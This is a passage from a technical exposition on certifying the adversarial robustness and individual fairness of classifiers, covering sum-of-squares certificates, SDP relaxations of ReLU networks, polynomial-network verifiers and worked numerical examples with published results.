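Each check can also ignore the other rivals. A point lies on the decision boundary between c and i only if the two classes tie and no third class scores higher, which would add K − 2 inequalities to each problem. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that dropping these inequalities leaves the critical radius unchanged. This holds because, on the straight line from the data point to the nearest point where any rival ties with c, the first tie lies on the true decision boundary and is no farther away than the endpoint.

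### A disc and its enclosing square

Take the margin m(x) = 2 + x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and the unit disc around the origin. This margin is saddle-shaped, but the identity

m(x) = (3/2)(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (1/2)(1 + x₁)² + (x₁ + x₂)² + (1/2)x₂²

proves that it is non-negative on the disc. The true minimum is about 0.240, at the point (−0.805, 0.593) on the circle. With the same multiplier, 3/2, a better choice of squares proves a bound of 1/5:

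m(x) = 1/5 + (3/2)(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (3/2)(x₂ + (2/3)x₁)² + (5/6)(x₁ + 3/5)².

The S-lemma guarantees that some multiplier gives the exact minimum, and here that multiplier is about 1.358. Any multiplier between 1.17 and 1.79 proves containment, so a solver's rounding errors don't invalidate the proof.

In the square that encloses the disc, both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. At the corner (−1, 1), the margin is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. A verifier that works only with boxes therefore has to return "undecided" for the disc, even if it finds the exact minimum over the square. The corner is outside the disc, at distance 1.414 from the centre, and no point within distance 1.086 of the centre has a negative margin.

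Cutting the square into smaller boxes and discarding those outside the disc would eventually recover the proof. After three rounds of halving both sides, the box at the bad corner lies entirely outside the disc and can be discarded. But the box next to it, with x₁ from −0.75 to −0.5 and x₂ from 0.75 to 1, overlaps the disc and has a minimum of −0.25, so it needs more cuts. The fraction of the enclosing box that lies outside the ball grows quickly with the number of inputs, and in ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25% of the box.

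### Quadratic classifiers on a box

If the adversarial region is a box, the S-lemma no longer applies and checking a quadratic margin is NP-hard. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) measures how much precision a polynomial-time method must give up. Its algorithms either certify that an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains no adversarial example, or find one in a larger ball of radius Γε. The approximation factor Γ is at least 1, and the check is exact when Γ = 1.

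For PTFs of degree one, the dual-norm formula gives Γ = 1.

For degree two, they prove that Γ = C√(log n) is achievable, where n is the number of inputs and C is a constant. The algorithm has two stages:

1. Solve the order-one moment relaxation, which gives a lower bound on the margin over the box. If the bound is positive, the classifier is robust.
2. Otherwise, read the SDP solution as a list of means and second moments, and draw random points from the Gaussian distribution that has those moments.

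The second stage works because a quadratic's average depends only on means and second moments. The average margin over the Gaussian therefore equals the SDP's bound, which is at or below the true minimum on the box. Awasthi and colleagues show that a single draw has a margin at or below this average with some fixed positive probability, so a few repetitions almost certainly produce a misclassified point. However, draws can fall outside the box. Each coordinate has a mean of size at most ε and a standard deviation of at most ε, and the largest of n coordinates is typically of order ε√(log n).

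If the true critical radius is r*, the SDP therefore certifies a radius of at least r*/(C√(log n)). Few low-order relaxations have such a guarantee in advance. For the triangle from the maximum-cut example, the margin 1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has minimum 1 − ε² on a box of radius ε, so r* = 1. The order-one bound is 1 − 1.5ε², which certifies radii up to 0.816. The factor √(log n) grows very slowly with n, from 2.6 for 784 pixels to 3.7 for a million.

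A much better factor is unlikely. For quadratics without linear or squared terms, improving Γ is equivalent to finding a better approximation for the well-studied problem of maximising Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with each xᵢ equal to ±1. A factor of Γ in the radius corresponds to Γ² in the value. The best known algorithm for that problem has a factor of order log n, and for some constant c > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of (log n)ᶜ unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time.

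Awasthi and colleagues then use the verifier in training. The score of a quadratic PTF is linear in its coefficients, so the coefficients that make it robust at every training point form a convex set. The verifier finds the constraints that a candidate violates. If some quadratic PTF makes no errors under perturbations of size ε, then given enough data, the algorithm finds one whose error rate under perturbations of size ε/Γ is as low as the user likes. Without an adversary, the same learning problem takes polynomial time and doesn't lose the factor Γ.

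Their hardness theorem shows that if it is NP-hard to approximate the ±1 problem within a factor η, then no polynomial-time learner for quadratic PTFs can achieve a Γ of smaller order than √η, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. The proof starts from a quadratic that is hard to verify and constructs about n² labelled points, chosen so that any quadratic that classifies them correctly has nearly the same coefficients. Without these points, the learner could return a different quadratic that is easier to verify. With a single data point, for instance, a constant classifier is perfectly robust. A second theorem shows that if Γ must equal 1, no polynomial-time learner can achieve even an error rate just below one in four.

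The experiments apply a related SDP to neural networks rather than PTFs, and use it only as an attack. The networks have one hidden layer of 1,024 units and were trained on handwritten digits. At ε = 0.3, on a network trained to resist projected gradient descent (PGD), the SDP attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images that PGD had also broken, and on 244 of 800 that had survived it. At ε = 0.01, it broke all 138 images that PGD had broken, and 45 of the 100 survivors whose two highest scores were closest together. Each SDP took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer, so the attack tried only one rival class per image, and the success rates are probably underestimates. They are good evidence that these networks are less robust than the PGD results suggested. But Awasthi and colleagues report no certification rates, so the experiments don't show how tight the SDP's lower bounds are in practice.

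### Fairness as containment for pairs of people

An adversarial region need not surround a data point. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, apply sum-of-squares certificates to *individual fairness*, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. Their region is a set of pairs (x, x′). Both members must have valid attributes, and the two may differ in each attribute by at most a threshold that the user sets. The margin is

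δ + f(x) − f(x′),

where δ is the largest acceptable difference in score. One inequality is enough because swapping x and x′ gives the other. For a polynomial kernel of degree d, the margin is a polynomial of degree d in twice as many variables as the model has inputs. The larger problem has to be solved only once per model, since a single certificate covers every possible person.

For attributes that take only a few values, the verifier can check each combination of values separately or add an equation, such as xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) = 0 for a yes-or-no attribute. It can also let an attribute such as age take fractional values. This enlarges the region, so a proof remains valid, but a counterexample may describe a person who cannot exist.

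In the experiments, the pairs could differ in any way in their protected attributes and had to agree in everything else. These are the results for kernels of degree two, with δ = 0:

| Data | Inputs | Protected attributes | Ordinary training | Protected attributes set to zero in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | Sex and marital status | No bias, 78 min | No bias, 77 min |
| Credit | 10 | Gender, ethnicity | No bias, 34 s | No bias, 32 s |
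| Adult (income) | 8 | Race | Undecided, 10 s | Undecided, 11 s |
| Fraud Detection | 9 | Ethnicity | Undecided, 18 s | Undecided, 17 s |

Going from 10 inputs to 20 multiplied the time by about 140 on a machine with 32 processors. The German Credit models were also weak, with a test accuracy of about 70%, which a model that approves everyone would also achieve.

The two undecided results in the last column are surprising because all four models were fair by construction. A polynomial kernel uses an attribute only through inner products with the training points, so an attribute that is zero in all of them has no effect on the score, and f(x) − f(x′) is zero for every pair. The verifier probably failed on two models because the true minimum was exactly equal to the threshold, so a tiny rounding error in the solver was enough to prevent a proof. A small positive δ would have left room for that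 error.

A threshold of zero is also stricter than fairness requires, since a classifier is fair as long as the two scores always have the same sign. A pair may consist of the same person twice, so the smallest difference is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the protected attributes never change the score. For linear classifiers, John and colleagues bound the product f(x)f(x′) instead. With a polynomial kernel, one could add f(x′) ≥ 0 to the constraints and prove that f(x) ≥ 0, which keeps the degree at d.

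Setting protected attributes to zero does not have the same effect with a Gaussian kernel, because an attribute still adds to the distance between a person and the training points. John and colleagues used a different method for these kernels and found biased pairs in two of the four Gaussian models they had trained with those attributes set to zero. Such pairs are easy to confirm by evaluating the model. In one pair from a linear income model, changing a 60-year-old professional's race from "White" to "Other" moved the prediction from above $50,000 to below it. Random testing is a poor substitute for the verifier. With 50,000 samples, it found no biased pairs in six German Credit models, although the verifier had found biased pairs in two of them.

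### Polynomial networks

A polynomial network of degree N computes its scores from an input x by the recursion

h₁ = W₁ᵀx,  hₙ = (Wₙᵀx) ∗ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁,  f(x) = C h_N + β,

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each step raises the degree by one. The margin 2 + x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is a network of this kind with degree two and a single hidden unit: h₁ = x₁, the second layer multiplies it by 2x₂ and adds x₁, and β = 2.

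The recursion stores a polynomial compactly. A degree-four network with 784 input pixels, 25 hidden units and ten classes has about 79,000 weights, while each score written out in monomials would have about 16 billion coefficients.

The verifier that Abad Rocamora and colleagues built, called VPN, never writes the polynomial out. It works on a box, an ℓ∞ ball cut down to valid pixel values, with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ. To bound a margin m from below, it adds a term that makes the function convex:

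m_α(x) = m(x) + α Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

Inside the box, every product in the sum is zero or negative, so m_α ≤ m. The sum also adds 2α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If α is at least half the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue anywhere in the box, m_α is convex there, and gradient descent can find its minimum. This technique is called *α-convexification*.

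For the example on the square, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so α = 1 is enough, and

m_α(x) = x₁ + (x₁ + x₂)².

Its minimum is −1, at the corner (−1, 1). The bound is exact here because the added term vanishes at corners, but it is usually loose when the minimum lies elsewhere. A sum-of-squares certificate proves the same bound:

m(x) + 1 = (3/2)(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)² + (1/2)(1 + x₁)².

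This construction turns any α-convexification bound for a quadratic margin on a box into an order-one certificate. The best order-one certificate is therefore at least as tight, and it may be tighter because it can use a different multiplier for each coordinate.

If the bound is negative and an attack finds no counterexample, VPN cuts the widest side of the box in half and treats the two halves separately. This is *branch and bound*. Smaller boxes need less correction, so the bounds converge to the true minimum, and the method is complete as long as the minimum is not exactly zero. (The theory assumes exact computation. In practice, VPN estimates α and the minimum of m_α iteratively. Stopping early makes α too small and the minimum too high, and both errors favour certification.)

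Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare VPN with Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, but not with a sum-of-squares verifier. The Gurobi results suggest why they didn't use sums of squares. Gurobi needs the full matrix of a quadratic margin. For STL10, a set of colour images with 27,648 inputs each, that matrix has about 760 million entries, and Gurobi ran out of memory. The Gram matrix in an order-one sum-of-squares certificate would be about the same size. A margin of degree four needs an order-two Gram matrix, which even for 784 pixels has 308,505 rows and about 48 billion distinct entries. VPN only has to multiply its bound on the Hessian by vectors, which it does layer by layer without storing the matrix.

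On networks of degree two with 16 hidden units, VPN was about 250 times as fast as Gurobi for CIFAR10 colour images at ε = 1/255, and both certified the same number of images and refuted the same number. At larger radii, VPN ran out of time on up to 16 images in a test set, and Gurobi decided all of them. The next table covers larger, convolutional networks. Its last column is the share of images that the network classified correctly even under the attacks, so no sound verifier could certify more. DeepT-Fast is an earlier verifier that encloses the possible outputs in a simpler set.

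| Images | Degree | ε | Certified by DeepT-Fast | Certified by VPN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4 | 0.026 | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | 2/255 | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 1/255 | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 2/255 | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues say there is almost no gap between the last two columns. That is fair for most rows, but in the fourth row VPN left 14% of the images undecided. They also acknowledge that the method does not scale to high degrees and is still far from being able to verify the best-performing polynomial networks.

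### Solving for every critical point

Another way to get an exact answer is to find every point where the distance to the decision boundary could be smallest. For a data point ξ and a rival class i, Alexandr and colleagues solve

x − ξ + λ(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_c(x)) = 0 and fᵢ(x) = f_c(x).

The first condition makes the line from ξ to x perpendicular to the boundary, which is necessary at a nearest point where the boundary is smooth. With n inputs, the conditions form a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. *Homotopy continuation* finds all of the system's isolated solutions, including complex ones. It starts from a simpler system with known solutions and tracks each solution while gradually changing the coefficients into those of the target system. The real solution closest to ξ gives the critical radius and the nearest error for that rival.

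In the disc example, the boundary is x₁(1 + 2x₂) = −2. Eliminating x₁ and λ leaves

x₂(1 + 2x₂)³ = 8,

which has four solutions. Two are complex, and the real ones, x₂ ≈ 0.653 and x₂ ≈ −1.395, give boundary points at distances 1.086 and 1.787. The critical radius is therefore 1.086.

The number of complex solutions for a typical data point is the *Euclidean distance degree* of the boundary, which Alexandr and colleagues propose as a measure of how hard verification is. This degree depends on the classifier's parameters. A typical quadratic boundary in two variables, like this one, has Euclidean distance degree four, but a parabola has Euclidean distance degree three. The number of real solutions also depends on the data point. For the lower edge of the parabolic band, y = u² − 1, the origin has three real solutions, but any point on the y-axis below (0, −1/2) has only one.

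For a general boundary of degree D in n variables, the count is

D(1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

This count is 2n for a quadratic in n inputs, which is consistent with the S-lemma's result that quadratics are easy to check on a ball. For a cubic it is 3(2ⁿ − 1), or 3,069 with ten inputs, and it roughly doubles with each added input. Special structure can lower the count. Alexandr and colleagues found lower counts than for general cubics in "lightning" self-attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in language models whose outputs are cubic polynomials.

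The guarantee holds only if the method finds every solution. If the numerical tracking loses the path that leads to the nearest boundary point, the method returns a more distant one and overstates the critical radius, as a local solver can. Knowing the Euclidean distance degree in advance is a partial safeguard, because a user who finds fewer solutions than expected knows that some may be missing.

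## Checking neural networks by adding variables for the neurons

The scores of a polynomial network are polynomials in its inputs. Most neural networks instead apply a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), the function max(v, 0), to a weighted sum v at each neuron. This function has a kink at zero, so the scores are generally not polynomials in the inputs. Sum-of-squares methods still apply if each neuron's output gets its own variable, because a few polynomial conditions describe a ReLU exactly.

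### From a network to a polynomial problem

Let v be the weighted input of a neuron and x its output. Then x = max(v, 0) exactly when

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ v  and  x(x − v) = 0.

The equation allows only x = 0 and x = v, and only the larger of these satisfies both inequalities. All three conditions are necessary. If v = −1, dropping x ≥ 0 would allow x = −1. If v = 1, dropping x ≥ v would allow x = 0. Without the equation, x could be arbitrarily large.

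In a network with several layers, each v is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the conditions have degree at most two however deep the network is. The margin, a difference of two scores, is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. A ball or a box adds only quadratic constraints on the inputs. Containment then depends on the minimum of a linear function over a set defined by quadratic constraints. This reformulation is exact, but the equations make the set non-convex.

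Some neurons don't need the equation. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on each v by adding up the smallest contributions its inputs can make, and an upper bound by adding up the largest. If v cannot be negative on the region, then x = v, and if v cannot be positive, then x = 0. Only the remaining neurons, the *undecided* ones, make the problem hard.

### The first-order relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues relax this problem at order one, which for quadratic problems is also called the Shor relaxation. For a box of radius ε around c, the certificate has the form

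m − t = σ₀ + Σ λᵢ(ε² − (uᵢ − cᵢ)²) + Σ αⱼxⱼ + Σ βⱼ(xⱼ − vⱼ) + Σ τⱼxⱼ(xⱼ − vⱼ).

Here σ₀ is a sum of squares of degree two in the inputs and neuron outputs together. The λᵢ, αⱼ and βⱼ are non-negative numbers, and the τⱼ can have either sign because they multiply equations. The Gram matrix of σ₀ has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each neuron. A network with 784 input pixels and 500 hidden neurons needs 1,285 rows, whereas an order-two certificate in the pixels alone needs 308,505.

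The moment view shows how much this relaxation gives away at each neuron. The equation x(x − v) = 0 is the same as (2x − v)² = v². A pseudo-expectation Ẽ satisfies Ẽ[q]² ≤ Ẽ[q²], so taking q = 2x − v gives

Ẽ[x] ≤ ½(Ẽ[v] + √Ẽ[v²]).

If v has a single value a, the right-hand side is ½(a + |a|) = max(a, 0). The bound becomes looser as Ẽ[v²] − Ẽ[v]², the variance of v in the relaxation, grows.

Any constraint that limits second moments therefore helps. Raghunathan and colleagues use interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper limits l and h on each hidden-layer output x, then add the quadratic constraint (x − l)(h − x) ≥ 0. Without these constraints, the relaxation left more than 90% of test images uncertified.

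### Two neurons on a square

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

x₁ = max(u₁ + u₂, 0)  and  x₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0).

If both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ equals 2u₁. If only one is active, it equals u₁ + u₂ or u₁ − u₂. The maximum of x₁ + x₂ on the square is therefore 2, so the margin K − x₁ − x₂ is non-negative on the whole square exactly when K ≥ 2.

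**The linear relaxation** treats the neurons one at a time. Each weighted input ranges from −2 to 2, so the relaxation replaces the graph of the ReLU with the triangle whose corners are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The top side of the triangle gives x ≤ (v + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½(v₁ + v₂) + 2 = u₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches 3 at u = (1, 0), where it allows both outputs to be 1.5 although both are really 1.

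**The first-order SDP** gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. Adding the moment bound for the two neurons gives

Ẽ[x₁ + x₂] ≤ Ẽ[u₁] + ½(√Ẽ[v₁²] + √Ẽ[v₂²]).

The first term is at most 1. For the second, v₁² + v₂² = 2u₁² + 2u₂², which is at most 4 on the square. Two non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2, so the second term is at most √2. Moments with Ẽ[u₁] = 1, Ẽ[u₂] = 0 and Ẽ[u₁²] = Ẽ[u₂²] = 1 reach the bound.

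The exact certificate contains √2, but rounding it to 3/2 in the multipliers costs very little:

29/12 − x₁ − x₂ = ½(1 − u₁)² + (5/6)(1 − u₁²) + (1/3)(1 − u₂²)
  + (1/6)(2x₁ − v₁ − 3/2)² + (1/6)(2x₂ − v₂ − 3/2)²
  − (2/3)x₁(x₁ − v₁) − (2/3)x₂(x₂ − v₂).

The last two terms are zero for the real network, and the others are non-negative on the square. This proves a bound of 29/12 ≈ 2.417. If the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, the SDP certifies it but the linear relaxation doesn't. If the margin is 2.2 − x₁ − x₂, neither certifies it, although the claim is true.

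The SDP does better because it keeps the inequality v₁² + v₂² ≤ 4, which forces one weighted input to be 0 whenever the other is 2 or −2. An average output of 1.5 requires a weighted input that is 2 three-quarters of the time and −2 otherwise. Without this constraint, the linear relaxation allows both neurons to do this at once, even though the average of v₁² + v₂² would then be 8, above the limit of 4.

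The SDP discards all information beyond second moments. In its solution, u₁ is fixed at 1, and u₂ has mean 0 and mean square 1. The only distribution of actual inputs in the square with these moments has u₂ = 1 half the time and u₂ = −1 the other half, which gives each neuron an average output of 1. For the first neuron to average 1.207 instead, v₁ would have to be √2 or −√2, which puts u₂ at −2.414, far outside the square, about 15% of the time. The second neuron would need the mirror image, with u₂ at +2.414. Both distributions have the same first and second moments, so the SDP does not distinguish between them.

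The SDP's advantage over the linear relaxation grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for bounding the sum of the outputs of m neurons, with d inputs in [−1, 1] and random ±1 weights. The linear relaxation cannot prove a bound below md/2, because at u = 0 it allows every neuron to output d/2. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. The proof of this bound can follow the two-neuron calculation. The sum of the m square roots is at most √m times the square root of Ẽ[v₁² + … + vₘ²], and a random weight matrix keeps that total small. When m = d, the linear relaxation's bound grows like d² and the SDP's like d^1.5.

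### Results on handwritten digits

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three networks for the MNIST digits, using 1,000 test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first two networks have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One was trained to minimise a bound on its gradient, and the other to minimise a bound from the linear relaxation. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained using PGD attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that each method failed to certify. The last row gives the percentage that the network misclassified under attack.

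| | Gradient-bound training | Linear-relaxation training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | does not apply |
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The two older methods worked only on networks trained for them. The linear relaxation is tight when few neurons switch between active and inactive within the region. In the network trained for the linear relaxation, about 20% of hidden neurons switched on a typical input, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. The SDP worked on all three networks. On the two networks trained with the older methods, it certified more images than the method used in training.

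On the third network, 9% of images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The worst margin the attack found averaged 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones, so a stronger attack may well succeed on some of the uncertified ones. Each SDP took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, five times as long as the linear program. Sparse and low-rank solvers, which the next section covers, reduce that time.

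### Quadratic constraints on activations

Fazlyab and colleagues approach the problem from control theory. They start with a list of quadratic inequalities that hold for every input to a neuron and its corresponding output. They then use the S-procedure to assign each inequality a multiplier, and solve an SDP to search for multipliers that prove the safety claim. For a single ReLU, the list contains the same three conditions as before. Unlike the earlier method, theirs also works for other activation functions and adds inequalities that link pairs of neurons.

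The pair inequalities use the fact that the slope between any two points on the graph of a ReLU is between 0 and 1. For neurons i and j, this gives

(xⱼ − xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ − (vⱼ − vᵢ)) ≤ 0.

Expanding this and using each neuron's own equation turns it into

xᵢ(xⱼ − vⱼ) + xⱼ(xᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Each term is a product of two constraints that the encoding already contains. Schmüdgen's theorem allows such products, but the first-order relaxation leaves them out. They make no difference in the two-neuron example, because both products equal 0.5 in the SDP's solution. This is consistent with the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, where linking neurons in the same layer didn't tighten the bounds but linking neurons in different layers did.

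They also compared upper bounds on the output of random networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks at each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | Quadratic constraints | First-order SDP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

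With one hidden layer, both SDP bounds are within about 6% of the exact value. With two hidden layers, the quadratic-constraint bound is 24% too high and the first-order bound is 34% too high. With more than two, the exact solver took too long, so the table shows which bound is tighter but not how far either is from the exact value. The weights were random, and trained networks may behave differently.

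By making the safety limit a variable in the same SDP, one can search for the smallest polytope or ellipsoid that encloses the network's outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues used this on a network that imitates a controller for a system with two state variables. They enclosed the set of possible next states and checked that the enclosure lay inside the starting square, which proves that the system never leaves the square. The largest square for which they could prove this has a half-width of 0.65, while the controller's specification allows states up to 5.

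### When the first-order relaxation is exact

Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a geometric test for whether the relaxation is exact. The entries of the positive semidefinite matrix are the inner products of a set of vectors, one for each variable and a unit vector e for the constant. If all the vectors lie along e, the matrix has rank one and describes a single actual input, so the relaxation is exact. Otherwise the SDP solution uses extra dimensions that the network doesn't have.

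Zhang applies the test to a modified attack problem, where the goal is to find the smallest input change that brings the network's output within distance ρ of a chosen target. For one neuron, the vectors v that can meet the target form a region bounded by a hyperboloid. The SDP finds the point in that region nearest to the original input, and is exact when that point lies on the hyperboloid's axis.

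Suppose a single neuron's input starts at −1 and the target output is 1. For ρ < 1, the output has to be at least 1 − ρ, so the input has to move by 2 − ρ. Solving the vector problem shows that the SDP finds this distance for ρ up to 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, it returns √(3(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.9, that is 0.755, while the true distance is 1.1. The true distance jumps from nearly 1 to zero when ρ reaches 1, because the starting output, 0, is then close enough to the target. The SDP's bound falls to zero continuously, so it has to be too low when ρ is just below 1.

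For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if the target is reachable and ρ is small enough, or if ρ is so large that the input doesn't need to move. With more layers, it is usually loose. In tests on a convolutional network for digits, it could be exact on every instance when the problem included only the first layer, but it was never exact with two or more. The ordinary verification question, whether a rival class can win, is the limit of Zhang's problem as ρ goes to infinity, where the relaxation is generally loose even for one layer, as in the two-neuron example.

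Adding a layer can loosen the relaxation even when it doesn't change the function. Zhang's example applies a second ReLU to the output of the first, which changes nothing because that output is never negative. Take v between −1 and 1 with Ẽ[v] = 0. For one neuron with output x, the SDP bounds the average output by 1/2, which is correct. Its solution has Ẽ[x] = Ẽ[x²] = 1/2, which are the true moments of x when v is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. But with these moments, the formula for the second neuron gives ½(½ + √½) ≈ 0.604, although the true average is still 1/2. The formula uses only the mean and mean square of x, and a variable that is sometimes negative can have the same mean and mean square, in which case a second ReLU would raise its average.

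### An exact convex formulation and the relaxations below it

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, give a convex formulation of ReLU verification with no relaxation gap. They write the whole problem in non-negative variables. Setting v = x − y turns the ReLU conditions into x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and xy = 0. On the square, the non-negative quantities 1 + uᵢ and 1 − uᵢ can replace the inputs.

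A matrix is *completely positive* if it is a sum of terms wwᵀ in which no vector w has a negative entry. If the moment matrix of the non-negative variables must be completely positive, not just positive semidefinite, its entries are averages over non-negative vectors. If the average of xy is zero, xy is then zero for each of these vectors, because non-negative numbers cannot cancel. With the linear equations imposed in the same way, every vector describes an actual run of the network, so the bound is exact. A positive semidefinite matrix allows negative entries in w, so positive and negative values of xy can average to zero.

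The exact formulation is convex but still intractable in general, since checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. It is useful as a reference point for the SDPs, which keep different amounts of the non-negativity. In the two-neuron example, the bounds are:

| Relaxation | Upper bound on x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|
| Linear, one neuron at a time | 3 |
| First-order SDP | 2.414 |
| First-order SDP with pair inequalities | 2.414 |
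| First-order SDP with every product of two linear constraints | at least 2.15, below 2.414 |
| Completely positive | 2 |

The fourth row follows from two calculations. Only one set of moments reaches 2.414, and it gives (x₁ − v₁)(1 + u₂) an average of −0.293. This is a product of two non-negative quantities, so adding it as a constraint rules that solution out and lowers the bound. But the following moments satisfy all the product constraints and still give a sum of 2.15:

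Ẽ[u₁] = 0.9,  Ẽ[u₁²] = Ẽ[u₂²] = 1,  Ẽ[xⱼ] = Ẽ[u₁xⱼ] = 1.075,
Ẽ[u₂x₁] = −Ẽ[u₂x₂] = 0.825,  Ẽ[xⱼ²] = 1.9,  Ẽ[x₁x₂] = 0.53875,

with Ẽ[u₂] = Ẽ[u₁u₂] = 0.

Each SDP in the table is at least as tight as the SDPs above it. The linear relaxation, however, is sometimes tighter than the first-order SDP. For example, if a single neuron's weighted input ranges from −1 to 3 and averages 0, the linear relaxation limits the average output to 0.75, while the first-order SDP limits it only to 0.866. Adding the linear bounds to the SDP gives a relaxation at least as tight as either.

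### Raising the order

Raising the relaxation order also shrinks the gap to zero in the two-neuron example. The box bounds the inputs and the ReLU equations bound the outputs, so the Archimedean condition holds and the bounds converge to 2. For any K > 2, some finite order therefore certifies that the margin K − x₁ − x₂ is positive.

No finite order certifies K = 2, however. Suppose there were such a certificate. At the corner u = (1, 1), where x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the margin is zero, so every term of the certificate is zero too. The derivative of the margin 2 − x₁ − x₂ with respect to x₂ is −1. A square that is zero at a point also has zero derivative there, so only the constraints that are zero at the corner can contribute to this derivative. Among these, x₂ and x₂ − v₂ have derivative 1, and the others have derivative 0. The equation x₂(x₂ − v₂) = 0 contributes nothing, because both factors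 are zero. The derivatives of the certificate's terms therefore add up to zero or more, which contradicts the −1.

The trouble comes from a neuron that sits exactly at its kink at a worst-case input, while the margin would fall if its output rose. In July 2026, Azuma and colleagues proved that order two is exact for a class of networks with one hidden layer and a box as the region. Their conditions concern the undecided neurons:

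- Each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron.
- Two neurons that share inputs depend on them through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Each neuron in such a pair also has private inputs, strong enough to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.
- If the margin depends directly on a pair's inputs, it does so only through the shared weighted sum and each neuron's own private weighted sum.

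The neurons max(u₁ + 2u₂, 0) and max(u₁ + 2u₃, 0) satisfy the conditions on the box [−1, 1]³. They share only the input u₁, and 2u₂ and 2u₃ can each outweigh it. This prevents the problem at the corner, because when a neuron is at its kink, increasing its unshared input (u₂ or u₃) raises its output without affecting the other neuron.

The proof splits the network into pairs and single neurons that have no inputs in common, so their certificates can be added. Within a pair, fixing the shared sum makes the two neurons independent. Azuma and colleagues show that it is enough to consider the smallest and largest values of this sum. At each of these values, the convex hull of each neuron's possible inputs and outputs is a triangle. Linear inequalities describe the convex hull of the whole pair, and each inequality involves only one of the two neurons. An earlier theorem for single neurons then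 gives an order-two certificate for each inequality.

These conditions exclude most networks in use. In a fully connected layer, every neuron normally depends on every input, so no neuron has private inputs, and the conditions fail with as few as two undecided neurons. The two-neuron example doesn't meet them for the same reason, and also because its neurons use different weighted sums, u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. The theorem is the first in this line of work to cover interacting neurons, but it doesn't extend to a second hidden layer.

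### Sigmoid and tanh

Unlike the ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has no exact polynomial description, so a verifier has to enclose its graph. Any such enclosure, once shifted and rescaled, also works for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which equals ½ + ½tanh(v/2).

Fazlyab and colleagues use *sectors*, the regions between two lines through the origin. For v between −2 and 2, the graph of tanh lies between the lines x = v and x = 0.482v, where 0.482 is tanh(2)/2. This gives the quadratic inequality

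(x − v)(x − 0.482v) ≤ 0.

At v = 1, the sector allows any output from 0.482 to 1, while the true value is 0.762. Narrower limits on v give a narrower sector, and combining several sectors with different centres gives a closer fit.

Khalife and colleagues search for better quadratics in two stages. They first solve a small convex program for the six coefficients of a quadratic q(v, x), aiming to make q positive at sampled points on the graph and negative at chosen points off it. They then use a sum-of-squares certificate to prove that q ≥ 0 on a strip containing the graph. The strip is built from a polynomial approximation and its error bound, as in the check for Gaussian kernels.

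A case that can be done by hand is the inequality x − v + v²/3 ≥ 0 for v between 0 and 1. The derivative of tanh v is 1 − tanh² v, which is at least 1 − v², so tanh v ≥ v − v³/3. The identity

x − v + v²/3 = (x − v + v³/3) + (1/3)v²(1 − v)

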